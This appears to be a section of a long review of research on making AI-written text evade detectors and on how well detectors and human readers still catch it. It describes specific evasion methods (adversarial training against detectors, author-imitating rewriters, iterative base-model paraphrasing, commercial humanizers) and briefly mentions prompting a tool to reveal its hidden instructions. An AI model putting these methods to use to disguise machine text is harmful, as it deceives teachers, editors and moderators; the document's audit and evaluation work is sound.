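Rivera Soto and colleagues examined what remains in a text after a model learns to evade a detector. They had three open models write pairs of responses and let a detector pick the more human-looking one in each pair. They then trained the models to prefer the winners, a technique called preference optimization. In a separate experiment, they applied existing rewriting methods to finished text. The test texts were Reddit comments, and four detectors scored them. SemDetect is the control for StyleDetect that compares meaning instead of style. These are the AUROCs:

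| Method | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models before training* | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| *Text before rewriting* | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
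| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Imitation of an author by GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35 and had the same effect on Binoculars. As with StealthRL, the text's scores moved from one side of the human range to the other. StyleDetect's AUROC stayed near 0.96, which requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.7 between the human and machine text. The models had learned to choose less predictable words but still wrote in a recognizable style.

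Training against StyleDetect itself also had almost no effect. This fits Rivera Soto and colleagues' view that such training gives a model no particular human style to aim for. It may also have failed because both responses in each training pair came from the same model. If neither was close to any human style, choosing the better one would give the model little guidance.

DIPPER and TinyStyler made the comments harder for StyleDetect to detect but easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. GPT-4o-mini had little effect on StyleDetect, even when given samples of a person's writing to imitate.

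Rivera Soto and colleagues therefore built a rewriter that aims at a particular author and at low detectability together. It needs examples of machine text alongside a person's version of the same content, and no large collection of these exists. The researchers created one in reverse by taking comments from about 63,000 Reddit users and having a model paraphrase them. They then trained the rewriter to recover each original comment from its paraphrases, using other comments by the same user as a guide to style. (Fine-tuning a model on one author's books is a more intensive version of the same idea.)

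In a second stage, they trained a new detector to recognize this rewriter's output and trained the rewriter to evade it. An existing detector such as Fast-DetectGPT measures one kind of trace, so a rewriter can evade it and remain recognizable in other ways. A detector trained on the rewriter's output can learn whatever other traces remain.

The researchers tested the finished system by rewriting machine-generated Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog excerpts. They used nine detectors, including three style-based ones, and measured the AUROC only over false-positive rates up to 1%. On single documents, no detector did much better than chance. Against each earlier method, at least one detector still worked, usually a style-based one.

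This result doesn't show that the rewrites are indistinguishable from human text. A detector also does badly at low false-positive rates if it scores the rewrites as more human than real human text, so poor detection could mean either a close match or an overshoot. In the paper's plots of 100 samples per method, these rewrites are closer in style to human comments than the other methods' rewrites are, but that comparison is only visual.

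The rewriter also reproduces the carelessness of online writing. Its product reviews contain "consistancy" and "there kitchen appliances," and one of its blog excerpts is entirely in capital letters. Such text might pass in a comment section but would be unsuitable for an essay or a job application. On an automatic measure of how closely the meaning matched the original, its rewrites averaged 0.85, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases. Each rewrite took about six seconds on one graphics processor, more than four times as long as DIPPER. Rivera Soto and colleagues consider this a drawback for large-scale use, but the delay would matter little to someone rewriting a single text.

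### Detection from several documents

Detection became possible again when Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over several documents, as Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem on sample size predicts. Every detector identified unaltered machine text almost perfectly with a handful of documents. Reddit comments from a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with five comments. Comments from the author-imitating rewriter stayed hard to detect with up to about 50, but its blog excerpts became detectable with five.

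Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which came only from Reddit. Blog posts are more formal and structured than the comments the rewriter learned from. The rewriter did well on Amazon reviews, which were also absent from its training but are closer to Reddit comments. Someone who wanted to disguise essays or reports might therefore need a rewriter trained on that kind of writing.

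All the texts were short. The machine-written Reddit comments averaged 58 tokens and the blog excerpts 104, so 50 comments contain about 2,900 tokens. Five blog excerpts contain about 520, roughly the length of a short student essay. Success on a single Reddit comment is therefore weak evidence that an essay would pass, though an essay isn't quite equivalent to several independent documents.

The style-based detectors also had 100 examples of machine text to compare against. In the test of the new rewriter, these examples came from the same three models that wrote the originals (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini), although none had been rewritten. A teacher or moderator usually doesn't know which model a person used, but Rivera Soto and colleagues report that StyleDetect still works with examples from other models, which makes this limit less serious.

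The published curves plot whichever of the nine detectors performed best at each number of documents. This is a sensible worst case for someone trying to evade detection, but a school or website would have to choose its detector in advance.

How the researchers pooled the human texts may matter more. Their test collections contain one text per author, such as 12,000 Reddit comments by 12,000 people, so each pool of human documents apparently came from many writers. Averaging over many writers cancels out personal habits that would remain in one person's posts. The experiment therefore shows that the rewriter's output differs from the writing of people in general, but not how often a detector would wrongly flag an individual with 50 posts.

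Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that institutions often already have several documents from the same person. Schools keep students' earlier essays, conferences receive several reviews from the same reviewer, and websites store the history of each account. But the person may have used AI for only some of these texts, which weakens the average across them.

The study included no commercial detectors, but Epoch AI ran a related test on Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The test used single passages from models imitating particular authors, without a specially trained rewriter. The Decoder reports that the detectors caught nearly all plain AI text but missed up to one in five of the imitations. For scientific writing, they missed between 24% and 29%. Imitating an author therefore helps AI text evade commercial detectors too, though they still caught most of the imitations.

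### Aiming for human writing in general

A base model already imitates human writing in general, since people wrote most of the text it learned to continue. Xu and colleagues tested whether commercial detectors recognize base-model text. They took the first sentences of 256 human and 256 machine texts, including news, encyclopedia articles, books and scientific abstracts. Base and instruction-tuned models continued each opening, and GPTZero and Pangram scored only the continuation.

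| Model, continuing human openings | GPTZero's average probability of human | Pangram's average probability of human |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B and for machine-written openings, although human openings made the continuations look slightly more human. These figures are average detector scores, not detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so they can't be used to calculate a minimum TV.

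Since base models don't follow requests, Xu and colleagues turned them into paraphrasers with as little extra training as possible. Like Rivera Soto and colleagues, they had an assistant paraphrase human passages and trained the model to recover the originals, but they didn't specify an author or use a detector during training. The finished model rewrote each machine text up to ten times, so that every round started from a version with less of the original wording.

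With each round, GPTZero and Pangram gave the text a higher probability of being human, and the text lost more of its meaning. The pattern held for Llama and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Very small models paraphrased badly, but increasing the size beyond about 4 billion parameters helped little. When meaning was preserved equally well, the system's text was scored as more likely to be human than text from DIPPER, StealthRL and the other methods tested.

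One example in the paper follows a machine-written news story about police officers who built a "crime scene" out of sand on a beach. These are its scores, with meaning rated by GPT-5-nano:

| Round | Meaning, out of 10 | GPTZero, human | Pangram, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8 | 8.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 20.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting changed the facts in this example, which Xu and colleagues present as keeping its core content. The first round gave the officers a "rural crime unit" that the original doesn't mention. By the tenth, the rewrites had added that someone filmed the officers and that the force was "appalled," and had changed the date of an earlier scandal from 2016 to November 2018. GPT-5-nano still gave the text 9 out of 10 for keeping the meaning. The paper's scores may therefore understate the loss of meaning, at least for readers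 who need names, dates and quotations to be right.

The method failed on GPT-4.1-nano, a closed model that Xu and colleagues trained on the same pairs of passages through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Over ten rounds, its paraphrases kept their meaning well, but both detectors continued to give them low human scores. Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's service may mix in its own assistant training, which they could not check. Starting from a model already trained as an assistant can't be the whole explanation, because the method worked on instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen.

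They also tried retraining only the last layer of a base model, which converts its internal calculations into probabilities for each token. With Llama, the human scores rose but the meaning deteriorated sharply, and with Qwen the scores stayed low. Retraining this layer should have been enough if passing as human were mainly a matter of avoiding suspicious words, so the difference that detectors respond to is probably deeper than vocabulary. This agrees with the evidence from grammar that banning a list of words leaves most of a model's style in place.

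### Whether detectors recognize AI or assistants

Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors respond mainly to the effects of assistant training and to the surrounding text, and much less to machine authorship itself. In an additional experiment that supports this, they further trained instruction-tuned models on educational web pages, without paraphrasing or a detector. The models' continuations regained much of the human score they had lost through instruction tuning.

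Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *Measuring, Localizing, and Ablating Alignment Signatures in LLMs*. They also had base and tuned models continue the same human openings, and detectors rated the tuned models' text as more AI-like. They then compared the models' internal activations to find a pattern associated with tuning, and suppressed it as the tuned models wrote. In tests with 11 models and six detectors, this lowered the detection rate for most of the models. Suppressing random patterns didn't have the same effect, so the pattern seems to cause part of what detectors pick up.

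GPTZero missed most of one base model's texts in the earlier RAID benchmark. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) found that Pangram 4 still misses most base-model text, and reports that Pangram considers such text outside its detector's scope.

How developers train detectors may be enough to explain this. Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, notes that Pangram uses a language model both to write counterparts to its human texts and to edit parts of the originals. Both tasks require a model that follows instructions, so the machine examples come almost entirely from assistants. Training on these examples doesn't require a classifier to distinguish a base model's text from a person's. Xu and colleagues' conclusion is therefore well supported for today's commercial detectors, but it doesn't show that base models leave no traces.

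Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers, which were based on grammatical features, were about 75% accurate on text from Llama 3 base models. If half the texts are human, that accuracy requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.5. Their passages were about 500 words long and different from those in Xu and colleagues' test, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that text can look almost perfectly human to GPTZero and Pangram but differ measurably from human writing.

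Detector companies could add base-model text and the output of these rewriters to their training data. Xu and colleagues published their data and models, and they expect commercial detectors to adapt. Bradley Emi, Pangram's chief technology officer, wrote in August 2025 that the company was researching how to detect humanizers. But he said Pangram would rather exclude gibberish than classify it, because human gibberish can't be meaningfully distinguished from a humanizer's. Under that policy, evading Pangram by ruining the text wouldn't count as a failure of the detector.

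Fluent base-model text is closer to human writing than an assistant's text is, so a detector built to catch it may flag more people by mistake. Few people currently submit base-model text, so a company that widened its detector's scope to include it would risk more false accusations to catch a rare kind of evasion.

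## Commercial humanizers put to the test

Auditors have run text through commercial humanizers and measured how often detectors still flagged the output and how the rewriting affected the text's quality and factual accuracy.

### Quality of the output

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) reviewed samples from 19 tools. Most were sold as humanizers, and the rest were paraphrasers such as QuillBot and DIPPER. All three researchers work for Pangram, so they have a commercial interest in showing that a good detector can catch humanized text.

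Some of the services were ordinary language models with hidden instructions. When Masrour and colleagues prompted one popular tool to reveal its instructions, it output that it should answer "in a conversational tone." Other tools use fixed rules to replace words with synonyms and leave the sentences otherwise unchanged.

The researchers sorted the tools by fluency and faithfulness, regardless of how well the output evaded detectors. Eight tools, including StealthGPT and GPTinf, mostly kept the original's tone and vocabulary level. Four lowered the quality but kept the message. The other seven often produced errors or nonsense, such as an invented citation to "Westwood, 2013" or a row of question marks mid-sentence. Undetectable AI and WriteHuman were in this bottom group because their output was at an elementary school level.

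GPT-4o then compared 25 samples from each tool with the unhumanized text and picked the more fluent version. It preferred the humanized version 26% of the time for the best tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. GPT-4o therefore usually judged that even the best tools made the writing less fluent, though it may favor prose like its own.

### Detection before and after humanizing

The Pangram team also tested detectors on academic essays. Two of the detectors were their own: a baseline classifier that had never seen humanized text, and DAMAGE, which had trained on some. These are the results at each detector's default threshold:

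| Detector | Human essays flagged | AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1.5% | 95.6% | 34.5% |
| Binoculars | 5.4% | 94.4% | 29.7% |
| RADAR | 51.9% | 70.7% | 79.3% |
| Pangram's baseline | 0.3% | 100% | 73.1% |
| DAMAGE | 3.4% | 100% | 97.5% |

DAMAGE's results imply that the total variation distance (TV) between the humanized essays and the human ones is at least 0.94, although GPTZero and Binoculars missed most of the humanized essays.

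Training on humanized text seems to have raised Pangram's detection rate from 73% to 97%, but the detector trained this way, DAMAGE, also flagged over ten times as many human essays as the baseline. With both thresholds set to a 5% false-positive rate, the baseline caught 95.7% and DAMAGE 98.3%. Most of the improvement at the default threshold therefore came from flagging more text, both human and machine-written.

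To train DAMAGE, the researchers put both human and AI documents through humanizers and labeled each by its original author. They wanted the classifier to detect traces of the model that wrote the text and ignore those left by the humanizer. This design should protect people whose essays have gone through a humanizer from being falsely flagged, but the researchers don't report a false-positive rate for such essays.

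They used only the best tools for this training data. When they added output from the worse ones, the detection rate rose slightly, to 98.9%, but the false-positive rate rose from 3.5% to 6.0%. Pangram still faces this trade-off. Emi wrote in August 2025 that several of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but that the company doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

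Masrour and colleagues then built a humanizer to attack their own detector, DAMAGE. They collected humanized essays that DAMAGE had missed and fine-tuned GPT-4o to produce them from the original AI essays. At its default threshold, DAMAGE still caught 93.2% of the new humanizer's output. The attack was probably weak, since the humanizer that Xu and colleagues later trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service couldn't evade detectors either.

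Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a larger test in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They work at the University of Chicago and declare no financial interest in the results. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. StealthGPT then rewrote the machine texts on its default setting.

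The error rates below are ranges across genres and, for machine text, across models. The RoBERTa classifier is OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2 text.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Machine text missed | Missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 1–51% | 15–95% |

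StealthGPT had little effect on Pangram, but GPTZero missed much of the rewritten text. GPTZero did worst on rewrites of novel excerpts generated by Claude Opus 4, even though the originals averaged nearly 1,000 words, which should have given it plenty of evidence.

Some of these figures are better than a customer could expect, because Jabarian and Imas used the test texts themselves to choose the threshold for each detector and genre that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Originality.ai's threshold for novels was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, it missed between 3% and 37% of the unhumanized AI text, depending on the model, while Pangram and GPTZero each missed less than 3%. Jabarian and Imas don't report results for humanized text at 0.5, but Originality.ai would presumably miss more than the 2–21% it missed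 at the chosen thresholds.

Nearly all of GPTZero's scores were close to 0 or 1, so it wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. When the researchers required a false positive rate of 0.5% or less, GPTZero had no usable threshold and caught no AI text. Pangram met the same requirement and missed at most 0.35% of the unhumanized AI text.

### Pangram 4 on humanized text

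In *IDEALENS*, a paper mainly about detecting AI-generated ideas, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested the newer Pangram 4 on existing benchmarks that contain both original and altered machine text. Across seven of them, its average detection rate fell from 99.7% on the originals to 94.7% on the altered versions.

That average understates the effect of humanizers because it includes much simpler alterations. The MELD benchmark, for example, consists of changes such as look-alike letters, odd capitalization and synonyms, and Pangram 4 caught all of its altered texts. On the three benchmarks that Rajendhran and colleagues label as humanizer output, Pangram 4 caught 78.5%, 94.2% and 94.9% of the texts, an average of 89%, compared with 99% before humanizing. The 78.5% comes from only 200 texts, and the 94.2% from about 7,700 texts rewritten by StealthGPT.

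Pangram 4 wrongly flagged about 0.3% of human texts on average across the paper's wider benchmarks. If that rate holds for human writing comparable to the 200 texts, catching 78.5% of the 200 still requires a TV of about 0.78. EditLens-3B, an open detector, caught none of the 200 and only 5% of the StealthGPT texts. It had caught about 90% and 95% of the originals, respectively. A student who checked a humanized essay with a free detector could therefore be falsely reassured.

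### Changed and invented facts

Masrour and colleagues placed StealthGPT among the best tools, but examples printed by Jabarian and Imas show it inventing facts. One AI-generated text recommended respectful terms for people of short stature. StealthGPT's version attributed the recommendation to "The Council of Mayo Clinic in 2017," which the original didn't mention. In a news story about cultural training for legislators, StealthGPT added a passage about whether law enforcement officers should understand Native cultures.

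Rajendhran and colleagues measured how much content StealthGPT changes by outlining the ideas in each text before and after rewriting, then comparing the outlines. Only 43% of the original items appeared in the second outline. However, the method misses some matches even when the words are identical. In another collection, it found 84% of the items after an alteration that only inserted invisible characters. StealthGPT therefore seems to keep about half of the content that the method can recognize.

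On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, about two-thirds of StealthGPT's versions were less similar to their originals than the closest 5% of texts that another model had written from the same prompt. Some of StealthGPT's success at evading detectors may therefore come from replacing what the text says.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked specific facts in the output of 11 commercial tools. They took the texts from the October 2026 edition of the public leaderboard AI Humanizer Benchmark. Each tool had rewritten the same 33 AI-written texts, including application essays, business emails and news articles. The leaderboard also publishes the probability of human authorship assigned by each of seven commercial detectors.

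Their program extracts details from each original and looks for them in the rewrite. The details are numbers and dates, names of people and organizations, and quoted phrases of at least three words. A number can appear in another form, so "$1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million," but a quotation has to match word for word. Twenty of the 33 originals contained at least one such detail, for a total of 56 numbers, 23 names and 15 quotations.

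In the table, the human score is the average probability of human authorship across the seven detectors. The next two columns give the share of documents in which a tool changed or dropped at least one detail, and the last three count the details affected.

| Tool | Human score | Documents altered | Altered, ignoring quotations | Numbers (of 56) | Names (of 23) | Quotations (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
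| WriteHuman | 0.96 | 65% | 58% | 13 | 8 | 15 |
| UndetectedGPT | 0.87 | 35% | 21% | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| Clever Humanizer | 0.81 | 50% | 37% | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| AIHumanize | 0.79 | 65% | 47% | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| GPTinf | 0.79 | 45% | 26% | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| HIX Bypass | 0.77 | 35% | 11% | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| SuperHumanizer | 0.74 | 35% | 21% | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| SmartHumanizer | 0.69 | 40% | 26% | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| StealthGPT | 0.60 | 55% | 53% | 13 | 6 | 14 |
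| Rehumanize | 0.18 | 45% | 21% | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Undetectable AI | 0.13 | 55% | 32% | 5 | 1 | 12 |

Each tool altered at least one detail in 35–65% of the documents. Many of these changes were to quotations, and most of those are harmless. Only six of the 15 quotations are statements by named people, while the others include sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion. The changes to numbers and names are more serious. Overall, the tools altered about one in eight numbers and names.

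The program sometimes flags facts that the rewrite preserved and misses facts that it changed. In a check of 20 pairs of texts, a second AI system agreed with 26 of the program's 31 flags, and two of the disputed ones were exact conversions such as "two decades" to "twenty years." In one missed change, the original advised resting "2–3 days before the event" and the rewrite said "the day before." The program counted the detail as preserved because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the rewrite. No human annotator checked the program's results.

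If evading detectors requires changing more of the text, tools with higher human scores should preserve fewer details. Across the 11 tools, the rank correlation between the human score and the share of details preserved was −0.46 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. This is weak evidence for a trade-off, though the data don't rule out a fairly strong one. The interval accounts only for the choice of source texts, so a different set of tools could give a different result.

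Altering facts didn't guarantee that a humanizer would evade detection. Undetectable AI and Rehumanize altered facts in 55% and 45% of the documents, respectively, yet had by far the lowest human scores. HIX Bypass had a human score of 0.77 and lost no names and only three numbers.

An open humanizer with 12 billion parameters did much better on facts. Wang and colleagues ran four versions of it, which store its weights at different levels of precision, on AI-written drafts based on US federal agency texts. Each version kept at least 97% of the numbers and almost 99% of the names, although these drafts contained more details per document than the leaderboard texts. The least precise version was about as good as the full model at preserving details and evading detectors. But each version reworded at least 12 of the 18 quotations, even though the prompt said to leave quotations unchanged. Thirteen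 of the 18 were statements by named people. Someone who humanizes a news story or a research essay would have to check every quotation against its source.

### Comparison with human originals

The leaderboard's human scores can't show how close a tool's output is to human writing, because there are no human texts of the same kinds for comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore used the federal texts for a second experiment with matched controls. They started with 92 human passages, including news from the US standards agency NIST and Federal Reserve speeches. A language model was told to rewrite each passage in stereotypical AI prose while keeping every fact, and the open humanizer then rewrote those drafts. The human, AI and humanized versions had the same content, so a detector couldn't separate them by subject.

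The researchers tested four older detectors and Jev, a general-purpose "decision model" that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. They asked Jev whether a human or AI had produced each text, without giving it examples. Detection rates in the table are at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | AUROC, AI drafts | AUROC, humanized | Detection, AI drafts | Detection, humanized |
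|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 | 73% | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 | 8% | 20% |
| RoBERTa | 0.435 | 0.661 | 4% | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 | 5% | 8% |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 | 4% | 5% |

Humanizing made the texts harder for Jev to detect, but they still differed greatly from the human originals. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 80% of the humanized texts and 24% of the human ones, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.56. The humanizer would have seemed much closer to success if only the four older detectors had been used.

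At that threshold, Jev attributed about 22 of the 92 human passages to AI, so it is unsuitable for accusing anyone. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate using the same 92 passages, so the rate on new texts could be higher. Some of the agencies' 2026 texts may also have had help from AI, in which case a few of these errors may be partly correct.

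Likelihood detectors did especially badly on drafts by newer models. For the 38 passages that GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite rewrote, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39. Both detectors usually scored the AI drafts as more human than the human originals. Removing the line breaks lowered both figures further, so formatting wasn't the cause.

Wang and colleagues don't know why this happened. It probably matters that the drafts are rewritten human texts rather than free compositions. They cite another benchmark, ARB, in which the same two detectors, at a 1% false-positive rate, caught 91–94% of text that models wrote directly but only 15–31% of human text that a model rewrote. The detailed style instructions may also have contributed. In their separate test of recent models, Wang, Rushing and colleagues found that specific instructions moved Binoculars' scores toward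 the human range.

Across all 92 passages, humanizing the drafts raised the AUROC of both likelihood detectors, just as DIPPER had raised Binoculars' AUROC in Shill and Nandi's tests.

Jev's lead over the older detectors may not extend to other kinds of text. In a 30-text pilot comparing leaderboard texts with unrelated federal passages, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did as well as Jev. The main experiment covered only one genre and one humanizer, and included no commercial detectors. The seven commercial detectors had rated WriteHuman's output 96% human, while Jev gave it an average AI probability of 0.86, compared with 0.93 for all the unhumanized leaderboard texts. Without human texts of the same kinds, nobody can tell how much of that 0.86 reflects real detection.

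### Who runs the leaderboards

The owners of the public leaderboards are hard to identify. Wang and colleagues identify AI Humanizer Benchmark and HumanizerBench only by their account names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A third, the similarly named AI Humanizer Benchmarks, describes its ranking as independent but names no operator. Readers therefore can't check whether any of the three has ties to a company that sells humanizers.

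AI Humanizer Benchmarks' *Best AI Humanizer* ranked GPTHuman first among seven tools in September 2026. Evading detectors counts for 42% of the score, preserving meaning for 32%, readability for 16% and consistency for 10%. The organization says its data and code are public, which would let others check the calculations, but not whether it chose the tools, texts or weights to favor a particular product.

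The rankings disagree widely about the same products. *Best AI Humanizer (August 2026)*, published on Substack, gave Undetectable AI a human score of 91.4%, but moved it down from first place because it made texts 79% longer. AI Humanizer Benchmarks gave it 82% for evading detectors in September. In October, the leaderboard that Wang, Zhu and Chen used gave it an average human score of 0.13. HIX Bypass came last for preserving meaning in the September ranking but altered the fewest names and numbers in the October one. Differences in detectors, texts and settings, or updates to the tools, could explain much of this.

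Some of the judgments also favor the winner. The Substack ranking put Clever AI Humanizer first and discounted its poor result on the detector ZeroGPT, on the grounds that ZeroGPT penalizes the formal vocabulary Clever produces. Detector rankings have similar problems. *Winston AI Is the Best AI Detector in Our 2026 Benchmark* ranked Pangram last of five detectors in a test of 91 documents. Jabarian and Imas had tested four detectors on thousands of passages and found Pangram the most accurate, although they didn't include Winston AI.

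### How retraining makes results obsolete

Detector companies can buy commercial humanizers and train on their output. To train DAMAGE, Masrour and colleagues used only as much humanized text as a basic one-month subscription to each tool allowed, and it made up 0.68% of the training data. A humanizer that works today may therefore stop working after the next detector update.

GPTZero has probably improved at detecting humanized text. It caught about a third of the humanized essays in the DAMAGE study, and between 23% and 74% of StealthGPT's output in the test by Jabarian and Imas. In a later comparison that includes text from GPT-5.2, GPTZero reports catching at least 90% of the output of every paraphrasing model it tried, more than Pangram or Originality.ai. The company ran that comparison itself and chose the tools, so the figures don't measure exactly how much the detector improved, but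 they make the 2025 error rates a poor guide to the current product.

Humanizers also change over time. In early 2025, the Pangram team found nonsense in parts of HIX Bypass's output and put WriteHuman in the bottom group for quality. By October 2026, HIX Bypass preserved names and numbers better than any other tool on the leaderboard, and WriteHuman had the highest human score. Humanizer companies can test their output against current detectors before each release, just as detector companies can test against current humanizers. Jabarian and Imas expect this arms race to continue and recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests regulators require of banks.

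An audit's error rates apply only to the humanizer and detector versions that the researchers tested. After a student hands in an essay, a school can check it again with a later detector, but a new version of a humanizer can't change it.

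## Whether human readers can still tell

Humanizers change how a text scores on detectors, but many users also need to convince a reader, such as a teacher or an editor. A reader who labels texts as human or AI is also a detector, so the limit that total variation distance (TV) sets on detection applies to people too.

### Readers who work with AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to label 300 nonfiction articles as human or AI. Half came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. A language model wrote a counterpart to each of these from the same title and subtitle. The freelancers read batches of 60 articles without titles, rated their confidence in each label and explained their decision. They received no feedback on their mistakes.

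The main results come from five expert annotators who used ChatGPT or similar models daily or weekly. Most were editors, writers or proofreaders. Their majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles, missing one AI article and flagging no human ones.

Two of the five batches tested evasion. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. In the other, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-Pro wrote articles with instructions to avoid the clues the experts had reported using. The last column gives the share of human articles flagged in the humanized batch.

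| Judge | Paraphrased GPT-4o articles caught | Plain o1-Pro articles caught | Humanized o1-Pro articles caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Average individual expert | 95% | 79% | 74% | 7% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% | 7% |
| Pangram, version for humanized text | 100% | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 77% | 47% | 3% |
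| Fast-DetectGPT | 57% | 87% | 23% | 3% |
| Binoculars | 60% | 73% | 7% | 0% |

The expert panel's vote identified the humanized articles, which most of the software missed. Individual experts were less dependable. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and missed all 30 humanized articles, while another flagged 23% of the human articles in that batch as machine-written. The vote corrected these errors because the experts relied on different clues.

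Each batch contained only 30 AI articles, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 90% even with a perfect score. The false-positive rate could be as high as about 2%, even though none of the 150 human articles was flagged. The humanizer was also a single prompt that guided o1-Pro as it wrote the articles. Russell and colleagues didn't test commercial tools, which rewrite finished text.

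The paper's title suggests that frequent users in general are good at detecting machine text, but the researchers selected the panel for accuracy, and most of the frequent users they recruited for it didn't qualify. After one expert stood out in a pilot test, the researchers recruited ten people with similar backgrounds and gave them five articles that most of the pilot annotators had misjudged. Five of the ten passed, and four of those then judged at least 54 of the 60 articles in the first batch correctly. The total of 300 articles includes those 60, so the other 240, on which the panel made its one mistake, are better evidence of its accuracy.

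The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. They also noticed a lack of originality and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One expert looked for names typical of AI text, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles included someone named Emily or Sarah. Paraphrasing didn't hide the vocabulary. The experts mentioned typical AI words in 88% of explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for GPT-4o's originals. Humanizing made vocabulary a less useful clue but introduced others. For example, humanized articles often named real people but used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do.

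In 2025, a language model could not replace these readers. GPT-4o caught only one of the 30 humanized articles when the researchers gave it the experts' list of clues. Newer models are much better at detecting AI text in general. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models who had written the prose in a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The newer models also quote the passages that led to their verdict, which had been an advantage of human experts. Software is also cheaper. A panel of five readers costs $10 per article at the study's rate of $2 per reader, while Pangram 4.1 costs about 38 cents for a typical document in Desai and colleagues' tests.

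### Untrained readers

The pilot test by Russell and colleagues included four annotators who didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.4. They tended to treat any unusual word as a sign of AI, and they attributed neutral prose to machines.

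Larger studies of untrained readers have found much the same. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of short news texts from 1,054 people, who used a slider to rate how likely each text was to be human-written. The average ratings of human and machine texts were almost identical, and readers rated text from small open models as likely to be human-written as text from GPT-4o. However, about 98% of the texts in the collection were machine-written. If readers saw them in that proportion, they judged human text only about 46 times, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference.

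Experience with student writing doesn't seem to be enough to identify AI text either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a test in which 63 university lecturers read passages resembling German theses. They recognized 57% of the AI passages and mistook 36% of the human ones for AI.

Brief training has helped little. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of accusations in Amazon reviews, training raised readers' accuracy on GPT-3 text only to about 55%. The experts Russell and colleagues hired had spent months or years working with AI text, but the selection process makes it hard to know how much of their skill came from practice.

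People who write with AI may also disguise it themselves. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned roughly half of them that a detector would scan the result. Another 251 people compared pairs of pieces and chose the one they thought a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Tabach found no difference between the groups in vocabulary, sentence structure or the other features measured, and concludes that readers noticed something else. But the statistical test treats 1,999 comparisons as independent when they involve only 21 writers, so one or two convincing writers could have produced the 54% result.

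### Imitations of established authors

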